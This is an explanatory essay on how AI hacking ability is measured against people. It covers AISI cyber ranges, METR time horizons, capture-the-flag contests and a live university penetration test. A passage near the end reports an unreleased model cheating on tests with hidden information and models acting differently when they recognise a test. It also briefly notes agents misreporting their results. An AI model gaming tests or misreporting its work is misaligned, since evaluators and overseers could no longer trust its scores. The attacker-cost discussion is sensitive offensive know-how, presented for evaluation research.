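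In hacking tests, some models are now cheap enough to run dozens of times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks and defence. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of runs that used 100 million tokens each, at the developers' advertised prices:

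| Model | Can anyone download and run it? | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | No | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Yes | $1.19 |

At the advertised prices, one run of Opus costs as much as about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Actual costs may differ, because AISI did not buy its computing for the two open-weight models from their developers.

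These prices are for each run, whether or not it succeeds. On a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 on average and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far. Larger token budgets often raise scores on such tests, but if every run stops at the same obstacle, 70 runs will achieve no more than one. AISI could not tell from the results whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or could not keep a long plan going. More attempts might help with the second problem if the plan fails at a different point each time.

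AISI compared the cost per success of pairs of models on shorter tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. The weaker model in each pair was much cheaper, but the comparison included only tasks it could reliably solve.

### Costs that automation leaves in place

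The cost c in the formula includes everything an attacker spends, including on attacks against people who turn out to be worthless to the attacker, and the price of the machine's output may be a small part of it. Herley calls a target viable if the attack would succeed and bring in more than it costs. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is viable and that the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find a visible sign, such as a job or an address, that is about 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. For comparison, Herley reports that even after decades of research on mammograms, a positive result is only about 14.5 times as common among women who have breast cancer as among those who do not.

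Cheaper attacks relax this requirement. If the cost of an attack fell to a hundredth, the attacker would need only one success in 2,000, and a sign five times as common among viable victims as among other people would be enough. An attacker with cheap enough software can therefore choose victims badly and still profit, provided that a wrong choice wastes only computing time.

Using a system that is worse than people often costs more than the price of running it, because a person has to check what it finds. Suppose a program reports possible flaws in software, one report in 50 is right, and an expert needs an hour to check each report. Finding a real flaw then takes 50 hours of expert time on average, even if the program is free. The problem is smaller for exploits, which a machine can test, than for choices of target.

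Copies of a system also make the same mistakes. Ten copies of one model may all misread the same document, so they are a poor check on one another, whereas ten human investigators will misread different documents. Defenders can exploit such regularities. At the university, a commercial spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails, but Czybik and colleagues noted that anyone who had spotted the pattern in the sender names could have identified the campaign.

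Language models can look for such emails too, with very uneven results. Heiding and colleagues gave two models the 51 AI-written emails from their experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all of them as suspicious, while GPT-4o flagged only 15%. Claude raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate emails, but with so small a sample its true false-alarm rate could still be above 10%. Screening 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9, which is less per email than the attacker paid, but the defender also has to screen all the legitimate mail.

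Herley pointed out that an attack on millions of people is hard to miss and alerts both defenders and rival criminals. Seymour and Tully expected Twitter to close their accounts quickly if they sent links to everyone, which is one reason their program selected its targets. Tailoring makes each message look different, but spam filters can still block the internet addresses that the messages come from. Heiding and colleagues allowed one cent per email for replacing blocked addresses. A defence that raised this cost to a dollar would matter more for an automated attack that costs a few cents per target than for a manual one that costs $40.

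The last steps of a crime may be the hardest to automate. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves depend on "money mules", who receive stolen money and pass it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley wrote that a mule can be used only once or twice, and that the shortage of mules, not of stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft. A program that steals ten times as many passwords would therefore not bring in ten times as much money.

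Heiding and colleagues did not model the time needed to turn a click into money, and acknowledged that this probably made phishing look too profitable. Suppose we add ten minutes of work for every click, profitable or not. At the US wage, the automated system's break-even value rises from about $50 to about $295, well above the $136 that an attack is supposed to bring in. At the global average wage, it is only about $23, and the attack is still profitable.

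Whether people still have to do those ten minutes of work depends on the task. In one of their 2018 scenarios, Brundage and colleagues described criminals who automate payment processing and conversations with victims of ransomware, software that locks up files until the owner pays. Language models can now hold such conversations. They are less obviously able to replace a money mule, who needs a bank account and must be willing to risk it.

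## How to compare a machine with people

Anyone comparing a machine with people has to decide which people to test, how many, how to pay and prepare them, how much time and which tools each side gets, and how to turn many attempts into one score. These decisions can change whether the machine comes out ahead, and published results often leave some of them out.

### The people and their scores

The number of people tested matters most for claims of superhuman performance. A system that is better than 90% of hackers has a 59% chance of beating five hackers picked at random, since 0.9^5 is about 0.59. Beating all five experts in a test is therefore weak evidence that a system is superhuman, whereas beating five thousand would be strong evidence.

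Preparation and pay matter because people can perform below their best too. A contractor paid by the hour has less reason to hurry than a contest player who wants a prize. Someone who has never seen the test's software will spend part of the time learning it.

How people are scored affects the comparison more than one might expect. Suppose five people each answer 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 60%. If they vote on each question, the majority is right about 68% of the time, and on 99% of the questions at least one of them is right.

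A machine's score can depend on how its repeated attempts are counted. If it solves a task once in five tries, its success rate is 20%, but it passes the task if any success counts. Counting any success can be reasonable for exploits, because an attacker can test them, but it is usually wrong for choosing targets. In either case, comparing the machine's best of five attempts with a single attempt by each person is unfair.

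Most published guidance is about disclosing these choices rather than making them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires reports to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. A report that calls them experts must also give their field and their education or experience. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI tests, awards 15 points if a test's makers state human performance and explain how they measured it, but 5 if they only mention it in passing.

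*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes giving people and machines the same worked examples and answer format, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for stating any remaining differences. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of claims about language tests, recommends stating how many people answered each question, what training they had, and whether their overall score is an average or a majority vote. It also recommends publishing each person's answers, so that others can recalculate the result and see how far apart the best and worst people scored.

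Developers have only partly followed such guidance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard, which covers much more than human comparisons. The developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

### Two hacking contests in March 2025

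Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, entered AI agents in two capture-the-flag contests against people. In these hacking competitions, solving a puzzle reveals a hidden string of text that earns points. Palisade ran both contests with the hacking-training company Hack The Box, and Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe them in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*.

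The first, AI vs. Humans, had 20 puzzles and lasted 48 hours. The best agent, CAI, solved 19 of them and came 20th. That put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, or the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one puzzle.

The second, Cyber Apocalypse, was an established annual contest with 62 puzzles. CAI solved 20 and came 859th. Of the 8,129 registered human teams, 3,994 solved at least one puzzle. Petrov and Volkov report the result as the top 10% of registered teams and the top 21% of active ones (more exactly, 10.6% and 21.5%).

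More than half of the registered teams had solved nothing, so an agent could beat them by solving a single puzzle. One of Palisade's agents, React&Plan, solved two of the 62 puzzles and came 3,199th. It finished ahead of about 61% of registered teams, but only about 20% of active teams, meaning those that scored any points. Active teams are the better comparison for hacking skill, since many of the others may never have tried. But this comparison slightly understates how the agent ranks among teams that tried, because it leaves out those that tried and scored nothing.

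Petrov and Volkov write that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans in Cyber Apocalypse, but they compared it with teams, which averaged just over two players. Hundreds of teams did better than the AI, so the result was not superhuman whether the comparison is with individuals or with teams.

Rankings also depend on when they are taken. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by CAI's developers, reports that CAI was sixth overall after the first three hours of the AI vs. Humans contest, when the developers paused it. Human teams could keep working for the remaining 45 hours, and CAI was 20th by the end. The early ranking is more relevant to an attack that must succeed before defenders react, and the final ranking to an attacker who has a couple of days.

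The choice of puzzles probably helped the machines in the first contest. Palisade wanted to make it easy for AI teams to enter, so it used only cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), which entrants could do on their own computers. It also set the difficulty so that React&Plan would solve about half the puzzles. In the second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, about two-thirds of the puzzles required interaction with another machine. Palisade also entered a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in both contests. It solved 19 of 20 puzzles in the first and 5 of 62 in the second. Petrov and Volkov attribute the drop to their own software, which they had not designed to deal with external machines.

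### Getting a machine's best performance

A test of a language model is also a test of its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance, and much of it goes into the scaffold.

Petrov and Volkov collected cases in which early tests had missed most of what AI could do. In Meta's CyberSecEval 2, models scored 5% on tasks involving a common type of memory flaw and 24% on a harder group of tasks. Google's Project Zero security team raised these scores to 100% and 76% with what Petrov and Volkov call straightforward changes to the agent. On another test, InterCode-CTF, researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% with GPT-4o. Palisade reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work.

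These examples show that a low score is weak evidence that a model cannot do something. A high score is stronger evidence that it can, as long as the model solved the tasks without cheating and had not already seen the answers.

Extra work on an agent does not always show in its score. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their agent before AI vs. Humans, while another entrant spent 17, and both agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. So did Palisade's Claude Code, an off-the-shelf product with a prompt for this kind of contest. Four of the seven agents solved 19, so the test was saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate good systems from better ones. The 500 hours might have made a difference on harder puzzles.

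The contest may also have missed some of the strongest systems. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build AI for offensive security, and none accepted. CAI's team, from another such start-up, entered without an invitation. Petrov and Volkov still recommend open contests as a cheap way to find abilities that a single testing team would miss. The prizes in the first contest totalled $7,500.

A fair comparison has to draw out people's full ability as well as the machine's. In AI vs. Humans, the AI teams worked about as fast as the best human teams. This surprised the organisers, who asked the human players how they had kept up. The players credited long experience with standard techniques, and one had spent years on internationally ranked teams. Comparing a carefully tuned agent with people new to such puzzles would have been misleading.

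Testers can also tune a scaffold so closely to the tasks in one test that it does worse on others. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, adjusts its scaffolds on a small set of tasks and then measures performance on a separate, larger set, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### The time horizon

A model's rank in a contest depends on who else entered. METR's time horizon avoids this by measuring a model's ability by the time a human expert needs for the tasks the model can do. A two-hour horizon means that the model can do tasks that take an expert two hours, though models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

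Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps.

1. Testers time experts on a range of tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, on tasks that took between a second and 30 hours. They timed people on 148 tasks and estimated the times for another 21.
2. They run the model on every task, about eight times each in the original study, and record successes and failures.
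3. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time people need for a task and p is the model's chance of completing it. The fit determines h and β. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, t = h × e^(−1.39/β). With a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and a β of 0.86, the 80% horizon is 20 minutes.

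This ratio of five is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A headline that gives a horizon without the success rate is therefore hard to interpret. The fitted curve also has a simple shape, so results on very long tasks affect its estimates for shorter ones. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limitations, points out that a model can improve on very long tasks and get a lower 80% horizon because the curve becomes flatter.

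The UK's AISI applies the method to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means AISI would expect the model to succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if it can use up to 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. Those tasks involve finding and using flaws in self-contained systems, which is only part of a real attack.

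The model also might not have an 80% chance at each such task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Whose time the horizon measures

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They are skilled but new to the particular task. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors make some repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer 10 minutes could therefore count as a task of 50 minutes to three hours. The models succeeded about as often as expected if task length was measured by the contractors'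 times, but less often than expected if it was measured by the maintainers' times.

This matters for hacking because an outsider attacking an unfamiliar network is like the contractor, while an employee who knows the network is like the maintainer. A model might match the outsider but be far behind the employee.

METR uses only successful attempts to calculate how long a task takes people. On the two longer sets of tasks in the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. If someone gives up after six hours, that suggests the task takes longer, so leaving out the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length.

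Even the type of average makes a difference. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the arithmetic mean is two and a half hours. METR uses the geometric mean, which here is the square root of one times four, or two hours. METR estimates that switching to the arithmetic mean would lengthen its task times by about 25%.

How hard people try may matter more. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses a different version of the horizon, based on where human and machine performance intersect. Its author acknowledged that METR's participants lacked strong incentives. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this version would be only 35.9 minutes. When two curves run close together, a small change in either can move their crossing point a long way.

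Palisade took its human times from the Cyber Apocalypse competition, without hiring anyone. Hack The Box records how long the median participant takes from first opening a puzzle to submitting the answer. From these times, Petrov and Volkov estimated a 50% horizon of about an hour. The clock presumably ran while players ate, slept or worked on something else, so the actual working time may have been shorter. Using only the best teams' times changed the estimate, but it stayed within the same order of magnitude.

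### Where the measure stops working

AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its hacking suite. Experts estimated the times for the rest, and may have guessed too high or too low. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for these six. If they are unusually easy or hard for machines, the estimated horizons of the strongest models will be wrong.

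The method also needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. If a model solves every task, including the 12-hour one, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200, because no task is long enough to show where success begins to fall. Two models from spring 2026 came close to this. Within the limit of 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate horizons.

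METR had the same problem with software tasks and warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Shorter measurements were also very uncertain. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The trend across many models is more reliable than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but estimates of their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

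In November 2026 METR published a new assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Adding longer tasks can make a saturated test informative again, but many valuable ones can't be checked automatically, so testers have to pay experts to grade them.

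The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for machines. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that took people about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that took about two minutes. Increasing a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

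A horizon measured in one field does not carry over to another. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. The measure hardly makes sense for persuasion, because an hour-long conversation is not necessarily harder than a ten-minute one. Researchers instead compare how much people and machines change listeners' minds. For face recognition, they can compare the error rates of people and machines on the same pictures.

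### How much work the machine may do

A language model can keep working for as long as somebody pays for it, so testers have to decide when to stop it. They usually limit the number of tokens it can use, and the size of that limit has a large effect on hacking results.

AISI and Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking skills, each gave models much larger token budgets than usual. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. Each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

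Token limits affect long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore stops many longer attempts before they could succeed. For the most capable models, raising the limit to 50 million increased the estimated 80% horizon from about two hours to about 14.

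AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare new models with old ones and still calculate a horizon. The limit is sensible for tracking progress but a poor guide to what an attacker could afford. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Fourteen hours at the average US wage would cost about $480, and a skilled hacker would charge more. A low limit might still be realistic for an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets.

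Extra tokens help most when the model gets feedback on whether its answer is right. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models in four fields, including hacking and medicine. In the hacking tests, models got feedback on whether they had completed the task, as players do when they submit an answer in a contest. Larger token budgets improved results substantially on those tests, but on a set of medical conversations every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

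Extra spending may help AI attackers more than AI defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of offensive hacking tasks, rose with spending, but neither more spending nor more tool use meaningfully improved results on BOTS v1, a defensive test. A comparison of AI attackers with AI defenders could therefore change with the budget, even if the models stayed the same.

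McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets and comparing generations of models at the same budgets. Readers can then see whether the score was still rising when the test ended. If it was, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Leaked answers and other distortions

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the web, where people publish solutions to old hacking puzzles. If a test's answers are in the training text, a model may repeat them without being able to solve a new puzzle of the same kind. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping tasks private or writing new ones. METR runs its private tasks only with providers that do not keep the data. As a further check, Kwa and colleagues used repairs to METR's internal software as test tasks, which they describe as uncontaminated.

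A model may do better on a test than at the work the test is supposed to represent, even if it has never seen the test. Developers train models on large numbers of tasks that a computer can grade, and most tests consist of such tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with changing surroundings or limited resources, than on tidy ones that took people equally long.

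Models also sometimes cheat on tests. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly using hidden information to complete difficult tests. METR searches its results for suspicious runs, which several people review before it decides on a final score. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use.

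These errors do not all favour the same side:

| Choice or error | Effect on the machine's apparent ability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting teams that solved nothing | Better | One solved puzzle is enough to beat them |
| Timing newcomers when the real rivals know the system | Better | Each task counts as longer |
| Best of several attempts against one attempt per person | Better | Only the machine gets second chances |
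| Answers in the training text, or cheating | Better | The score no longer measures the skill |
| Weak scaffold | Worse | The model lacks tools it could have used |
| Small token budget | Worse | Long attempts end early |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | Worse | Hard tasks count as shorter |
| Estimated instead of measured human times | Either | Experts may guess too high or too low |

The 16-minute figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too low as an estimate of what the model could do on such tasks, because AISI used a small token budget and a simple scaffold. It is probably too high as an estimate of how the model would do against a company's live network, since the tasks are self-contained and nobody is defending the systems.

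## Hacking: contests, live networks and simulated attacks

In August 2016, seven computer systems in Las Vegas attacked one another for several hours without human help. Each had to find flaws in programs it had never seen, repair its own copies and exploit the other systems' copies. DARPA organised this contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, and paid $2 million to the makers of the winning system, Mayhem. That same week, Mayhem competed against people in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference also in Las Vegas, and came last of 15 teams. Brundage and colleagues knew of this result when they wrote in 2018 that superhuman hacking might be some way off.

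Ten years later, in the online qualifier in May 2026, DEF CON's organisers penalised teams that solved puzzles with AI alone, but in the August final they let the 12 remaining teams use AI freely, 이 reported in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*. A contest with such rules no longer shows what the best people can do by themselves, which makes a human baseline for the strongest machines harder to find.

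### People with AI, and AI by itself

Reports on hacking contests often use "AI team" for both autonomous agents and AI-assisted teams. An autonomous agent chooses its own steps from start to finish. In an AI-assisted team, people direct agents, check their answers and take over when the agents get stuck. A win by an assisted team shows that AI helps hackers, but not that AI could succeed without them.

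NeuroGrid, perhaps the largest hacking contest to compare AI teams with human teams, mainly tested teams that combined AI with people. Hack The Box ran it for 72 hours in November 2025, with 36 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. The company's briefing *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one puzzle, and states that people oversaw the AI teams. Hack The Box sells training to security departments and wrote the briefing for their managers, which is a reason to be more wary of its hiring advice than of its counts.

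About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one puzzle, compared with 46% of the human teams. The briefing's main figure is that AI teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the human rate. Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each puzzle, then averaged the ratios, so puzzles that hardly anyone solved can greatly affect the result. Suppose 60% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve one puzzle, and 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve another. The ratios are 1.5 and 5, which average 3.25, but the average AI team solves only about 1.6 times as many puzzles as the average human team. Among the real teams that solved at least one puzzle, AI teams solved 27% of the puzzles and human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7.

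The AI teams' lead also shrank towards the top of the rankings:

| Teams compared | AI solve rate as a multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 |
| Top 25% of each side | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 |

The best human team solved all 36 puzzles and the best AI team solved 32. Three of the puzzles were not solved by any AI team. Comparing the two best teams is a little unfair to the AI teams, because the best of 958 human teams will usually be further above its group's average than the best of 120 AI teams. The figure for the top 5% is based on only about six AI teams.

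Those few teams had a median solve time about a quarter of that of the top human teams. Across all teams, Hack The Box reports that the AI teams were 43% faster by median, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. Both could be true if a few AI teams took a very long time on some puzzles.

Human oversight could involve very little work. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent that came fifth among the AI teams with 38 of the 45 flags. Its owner solved nothing by hand, but started the agent, watched for when the underlying model stopped, and encouraged it to try something new when it gave up. The agent was nearly autonomous, but long attacks require persistence, and a person supplied some of it here.

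In the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, another Hack The Box contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had an account for an AI agent, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Agents held 2.7% of registered accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. AI may have contributed more than this, since players could presumably also consult a model while using their own accounts.

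The agents may have put those teams at the top, or good teams may have been quicker to adopt agents. Fifteen teams solved every puzzle in 2026, compared with two in 2024, and the median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, down from 26. The puzzles, entrants and tools all changed between those years, and Hack The Box's data cannot separate their effects.

Codegate 2026, a contest held in Seoul that July, included an autonomous agent. The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) describes this "AI Hacker" as a special guest developed jointly by the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and the Codegate Security Forum. It worked on the same problems as the human finalists in a 24-hour final, according to 정 in *국제해킹방어대회 '코드게이트', 23일 코엑스서 개최*. 김 (2026) reported in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"* that it was seventh during the first day, and 유 (2026) reported in *해킹대회 첫 출전한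 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that it finished 18th.

CAI, the best agent in Palisade's first contest, had slipped down the rankings in a similar way, though its developers had paused it. One explanation is that agents quickly finish the puzzles they can do, and people then catch up by working on the rest.

The agent came eighteenth of 20 teams in the final, but the field was very strong. 박 (2026) reports in *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지* that 3,333 people took part in the qualifying round. The agent entered the final as a guest, so its result does not show whether it could have qualified. Its human competitors also had AI, and 유 credits the winners' success to the way they combined several AI models. The contest is therefore good evidence that skilled people could still add something in July 2026, but not that they would have won without AI.

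### Ten professionals on a live network

Players in a hacking contest know that each puzzle has a solution. Real networks are larger and messier, and many promising leads turn out to be useless. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison on the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines. Penetration testers break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked for at least ten hours of work. They gave several AI agents the same kind of computer to work from as the professionals.

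Lin and colleagues built one of the agents, a scaffold called ARTEMIS. Its supervising model sends other models to investigate different targets at the same time, and a separate component checks each finding before submission. They ran two versions. One used several companies' models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work, and the other used GPT-5 for everything. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

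The score for each vulnerability was the sum of its technical complexity and a weight for its severity, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. With D for the difficulty of detecting the flaw and E for the difficulty of exploiting it, the complexity was

D + E if the participant exploited the flaw, and

D − 0.2E if the participant only confirmed it.

The formula therefore favours people and agents who prove what a flaw allows an intruder to do. The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second overall, with 95.2 points. The best professional had 111.4 and the next had 90.0. Since a critical flaw is worth at least eight points before its complexity counts, one more good finding could have changed who came second. The ranking also depends on the measure:

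| Measure | Mixed-model ARTEMIS | Best professional on this measure | ARTEMIS's rank among the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 95.2 | 111.4 | 2nd |
| Severity | 54 | 64 | 2nd |
| Complexity | 41.2 | 67.4 | 3rd |
| Number of valid findings | 9 | 13 | 3rd |
| Share of findings that were valid | 82% | 100% | 10th |

The overall winner had also done a good deal of scouting before the official start, which ARTEMIS had no chance to do.

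The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, practically the same as a professional at $60. The paper's abstract mentions the second place shortly before comparing $18 an hour for "certain" versions with $60 for a professional, so readers could easily think the second-place version cost $18. The $18 version, which used only GPT-5, came seventh, and only six of its 11 findings were valid.

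Cost per finding is perhaps a fairer comparison. The ten professionals made 69 valid findings between them, counting a flaw once for each person who found it. At $60 an hour for ten hours each, a finding would have cost about $87, compared with about $66 for the mixed-model version and $30 for the GPT-5 version. These figures treat trivial and critical flaws alike, and they leave out the cost of the researcher who watched each agent throughout, ready to stop it. Even so, the GPT-5 version outperformed half of the professionals for less than a third of the hourly cost. That result is closer to what Brundage and colleagues meant by "efficient" than the second-place finish is.

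Much of ARTEMIS's result came from its scaffold. GPT-5 beat five professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two when run in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and none when run in a simpler research agent called CyAgent. Codex reported the task complete in under 20 minutes. Yet on Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Apparently a scaffold can matter a lot over ten hours in an unfamiliar network even if it hardly matters on short puzzles, and a test on puzzles alone would not have shown this.

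The agents often made mistakes that a professional would not. ARTEMIS works through text commands and had trouble with anything that required looking at a screen. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical flaw in a machine with a graphical control page, while ARTEMIS reported some minor problems with the page and moved on. It also reported failed logins as successful. But both versions got into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers could not open it.

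The researchers gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, to test whether it lacked the skill to find them or just hadn't thought to look. With the hints, it found each flaw at least once. The hard part seems to have been recognising what was worth pursuing rather than carrying out the attack.

The network was real, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have stopped. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, since most last one or two weeks. The professionals might have gained more than the agents from extra time, as the human teams did at AI vs. Humans.

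### The UK's simulated networks

The ARTEMIS study tested models from 2025. For the most capable models of 2026, much of the best evidence on long attacks comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which nobody else depends on and which AISI can reset after every run. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI built them because puzzles from public contests were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced AI, and revealed little about how a system copes with monitoring.

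AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office computers, so the result does not show how well it could attack industrial equipment.

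AISI reported that by May a newer version of the same model had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with one from about 26% to 88%. The newer version of Mythos Preview may be better than GPT-5.5 on this range, but ten runs each are too few to establish that. The evidence is much clearer that models had begun to complete whole simulated attacks, which none had done before April.

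Both ranges were easy targets in some respects, because the models began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. So AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it contains no route planted by its designers. AISI told the models to obtain an administrator's credential for the research part of the network and gave them no hints.

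Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports AISI's results, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers of runs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

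A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and wrote their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It matters because a model can usually solve a planted route by recognising a known type of weakness, but here the models had to do some research.

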